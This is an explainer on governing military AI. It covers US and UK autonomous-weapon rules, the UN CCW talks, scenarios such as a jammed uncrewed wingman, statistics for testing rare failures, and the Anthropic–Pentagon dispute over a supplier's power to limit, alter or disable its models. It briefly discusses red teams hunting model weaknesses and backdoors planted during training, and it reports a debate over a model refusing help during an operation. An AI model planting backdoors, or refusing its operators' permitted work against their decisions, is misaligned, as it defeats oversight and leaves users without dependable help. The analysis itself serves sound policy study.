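The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

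The directive bans neither kind. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

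In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No replacement seems to have been published by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill is enacted, only Congress could change this wording, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

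Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is broader and covers weapons in less detail. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 to govern all its AI, from maintenance software to targeting. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer who is accountable for its AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A project team therefore knows who must sign off its work but has to decide for itself what involvement suits a given weapon.

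### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the treaty worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

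According to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the July draft of that report would prohibit such weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded complaints from some participants in January that wording on reliability and predictability was no longer in the text. By July the draft again required both, along with traceability and explainability.

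The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer included a limit on the kinds of object autonomous weapons may attack.

In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with this work. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The meeting ended on the 21st with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, but a diplomat from a country that favours new laws thought it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

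All 128 member states must agree to any decision, so one objector can block a treaty. Some observers told Reuters that governments should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so and got treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither. Several of the countries that make autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a treaty reached the same way.

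### Judgment compared with control

American officials distinguish judgment from control. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require anyone to steer it by hand. A commander can make all of those decisions before launch.

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Supporters usually mean that a person understands what the weapon will do, has reliable information about the target, and can limit or stop the attack in time. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully be held responsible without such control.

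The same weapon can meet one standard but not the other. An officer who studies an area carefully, confirms that only military radars operate there, and launches a Harpy has exercised considerable judgment, but cannot count on recalling the weapon during the next two and a half hours. An operator who can stop every strike but approves each one after a 20-second glance has formal control and exercises almost no judgment. Campaigners would answer that such control is not meaningful, and the main advantage of the word "meaningful" over "appropriate" is that it allows this objection.

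A fixed standard for human judgment would suit some weapons badly, which is the case for requiring an "appropriate" level instead. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to work, and requiring a person to approve every burst might get the crew killed. But the same flexibility lets a government decide that very little judgment is appropriate, and outsiders have no agreed measure for disputing that decision.

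The UN experts combined judgement and control. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey has since told the group that the control wording sets no new legal standard and need not mean constant direct control. Both sides can accept the phrase for opposite reasons, which makes agreement easier, but an engineer could not work out from it what to build.

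### A wingman that loses its link

Jamming could cut the link to an uncrewed wingman after a fighter pilot has approved an attack on a distant aircraft but before the wingman fires. The 2012 version of the American directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that had lost communications from attacking targets that no operator had selected. The current definition of "semi-autonomous" leads to the same result, so the wingman may finish the approved attack but may not choose another target.

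The system must also finish an engagement within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further input from the operator, and without a communications link it can only stop. The directive does not specify how long an approval lasts.

A rule that ends the approval when the wingman loses track of the target would be better than a time limit alone. If the target flies at 250 metres a second and the wingman's sensors lose it for 20 seconds, it could be anywhere within a radius of 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After a minute, the area grows to about 707 square kilometres. An aircraft that the wingman then picks up in that area may be a different one, and treating it as the approved target would amount to selecting a new target.

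The pilot is responsible for approving the target on the information available, the commander for letting the attack continue without a link, and the officials who accepted the aircraft for how it behaves when the link fails. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software, but did not divide it between the pilot and the commander.

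The laws of war have a gap here too. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Its drafters in the 1970s assumed that a person would be watching. If only the wingman's sensors could detect that the target was an airliner, it is unclear whether that would count as "apparent" under the rule.

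### A munition whose target has driven away

A crew launches a loitering munition at a rocket launcher 20 minutes' flight away. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel about 17 kilometres before the munition arrives.

If the operator selected that one launcher, the munition may search for it within its limits but must give up if it cannot find it. If it attacks a different vehicle, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, and its makers should have taken it through the senior review. If the operator instead selected "rocket launchers in this valley", a second launcher would arguably belong to the selected group, and the munition would still count as semi-autonomous. The directive sets no limit on the size of such a group or its area. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the Pentagon's categories are probably too coarse to deal with different kinds of target group.

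The ICRC raises a related problem, in which the target does not move but its status changes. A civilian bus is a military target while it carries soldiers. If it returns to carrying ordinary passengers before the munition arrives, it is protected again but looks the same. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and radars. Earlier UN drafts contained this limit, and its removal is a loss because no improvement in image recognition would solve the problem of the bus. However, the limit would not help if the model mistook a bus for a launcher.

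Whoever chose the area and the flight time bears most of the responsibility, since they could foresee that a wheeled vehicle would move. If the munition attacked something outside the limits its crew had set, the cause more likely lies with its designers and testers. The directive gives duties to officials and soldiers, so a manufacturer's liability would depend on its contract and national law.

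The June White House memorandum may have made such weapons harder to justify, perhaps by accident. It requires the armed forces to ensure that their AI is controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a munition that has no working link. The definition does not mention limits set before launch, though the Pentagon could argue that these are enough.

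### A command post with a false picture

An enemy could insert a false track into a shared air picture and lead an air defence crew to fire at an airliner, even if the interceptor works perfectly and the crew approves the launch as the rules require.

The 2012 version of the American directive lists enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Designers therefore have to reduce the chance that such an attack leads a weapon to hit the wrong target. But the directive applies to weapons, and the software that builds the picture may not count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should change its definitions to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The argument is stronger now that AI is taking on more of the earlier steps in that chain. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon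 approved in April 2026 opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

Perhaps no one on the defending side broke the law. Officers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but courts judge them on the information they could reasonably have had at the time. If the false track passed every check, a crew with a minute to act may have behaved reasonably. The state can still compensate the victims' families without accepting legal liability, as the United States agreed to do in 1996 for those killed on Iran Air flight 655. Whether the enemy broke the law depends on what it intended. False radar tracks are normally a lawful ruse, but a force that disguised an airliner as a bomber to get it shot down would share responsibility for killing the passengers.

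None of these rules specifies how many independent sources a crew needs before it fires, or who is responsible for questioning the tactical picture. The *Gettysburg* case suggests that, in practice, blame goes to the person who gave the order, even when faulty equipment helped mislead the crew.

### What a test can prove

Engineers test AI for aircraft and weapons in stages. They first run the software in simulation, often many thousands of times. Then they connect the real computers and feed them simulated sensor signals. Next, they fly the system with a safety pilot or over an empty range. Most of the publicised wingman tests had reached this stage in late 2026. Finally, ordinary crews use the system in exercises that imitate combat. Each stage is more realistic than the last but allows far fewer trials.

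Rare failures are hard to rule out without many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
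| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Only simulation can supply numbers like those in the last two rows, and simulated trials are evidence only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. A major software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

An adaptive enemy creates a different problem, which more trials of the same kind do not solve. Suppose a system can meet 1,000 equally common situations and always fails in one of them, an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Testers who run 300 random trials have a 74 per cent chance of never meeting that situation and so reporting no failures. But an enemy would look for that situation and then create it every time.

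The list of situations is not fixed either. If ten conditions, such as weather, altitude and type of jamming, each have five settings, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations, and the enemy can introduce another condition after the tests end. The American directive still requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Testers can meet this requirement only for countermeasures they have thought of.

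The US Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine how the service tests AI. Their 2023 report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable way to test AI. It recommended that the Air Force put a senior leader in charge of AI testing, keep testing systems after it fields them, and pay more attention to deliberate attacks. Continuous testing suits trained models, whose accuracy can drop as the world changes, but it requires people and recorded data for as long as the system is used.

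The White House memorandum gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate" and after review by White House officials, so outsiders may never be able to check them.

### What red teams add

A red team searches directly for the worst case. It can study the model, guess where it is weak and concentrate its trials there, so it may find a flaw in a week that random testing would miss for years. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, because the next team may have more time, better information or a cleverer idea.

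Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose the first finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found a third of the weaknesses the first team found, so it has probably found about a third of all weaknesses, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 18 different weaknesses between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

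In 2025, DARPA was still answering questions from prospective contractors for SABER, its two-year red-team programme, so firm results are unlikely before 2027, and none appear to have been published so far. The US Air Force ordered its first production uncrewed wingmen in June 2026. Unless similar work is under way in secret, the Air Force is buying the aircraft before it has the evidence SABER was set up to produce.

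If a red team also tried to deceive crews, officials could measure "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the share of attacks the crews wrongly approved. Neither the American directive nor the ICRC's account of the UN draft mentions such a test.

### Certification before purchase, or speed

Supporters of certification want proof that a weapon works before a government commits to buying it. After that, changes are expensive and the people who approved the purchase have a reason to defend it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has studied procurement for this reason. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, summarises the argument that procurement is when officials specify how people will work with the machine, carry out legal reviews and check that it is safe. Aegis is an example of what can go wrong when users test a system late. Its display did not show whether an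 aircraft was climbing.

The opposing argument is that delay also kills people. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not let slow bureaucracy hold it up when the threat moves so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). There is also a technical argument for speed, because the jammers used in a year-long test may be out of date by the time the weapon is certified.

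An invented example shows when testing new air defence software is worth the delay. The software would stop ten more drones a month, which would otherwise kill five people on average, so a three-month test would lead to 15 deaths. But the software might contain a fault that brings down an airliner with 150 people aboard. The test would save more lives than are lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of that by more than ten percentage points. It is probably not worth the delay for a base under nightly attack and far from any air route, but near a busy airport in peacetime, the delay would lead to almost no deaths.

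The argument for speed is therefore strongest for defensive weapons in a war that has already begun, and much weaker for an uncrewed wingman that will not be used in combat for years. An air force can also approve a system in steps, for example by first allowing the software to recommend targets over open sea and extending its use as evidence accumulates. This works only if someone has the authority to refuse the next step, and a service that has already bought 150 aircraft will be reluctant to refuse.

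### The supplier as a point of influence

Tests before purchase also cannot show what a supplier will do afterwards. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. If it delivers a finished copy instead, it can no longer do either, but it has already trained the model to accept some requests and refuse others. An enemy who breaks into the company may gain the same influence.

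In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court over this possibility. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court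 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern is reasonable in principle. A commander who relies on a model to plan an air defence should not discover during an attack that it refuses to help, and voters did not elect the company that decided what it would refuse. The White House memorandum turns this concern into a general policy that no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

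But a limit that a company states openly differs from a hidden flaw, because the Pentagon can read it before signing, test whether the model follows it, and buy from someone else if it objects. Every software supplier, including the companies that write mission software for the wingmen, can also influence its product to some degree, so this ability alone does not show that a supplier is dangerous. Anthropic's supporters can add that developers know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do. If companies fear losing their contracts, they may be slower to warn that a model is not reliable enough to choose targets.

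Whichever side wins, it would help for the government to run a fixed copy of each model on its own computers, check a cryptographic signature before each use, and keep a second supplier ready. The memorandum already favours using several vendors. These measures would prevent a supplier from secretly changing a model after delivery, but they would not remove a backdoor planted during training.
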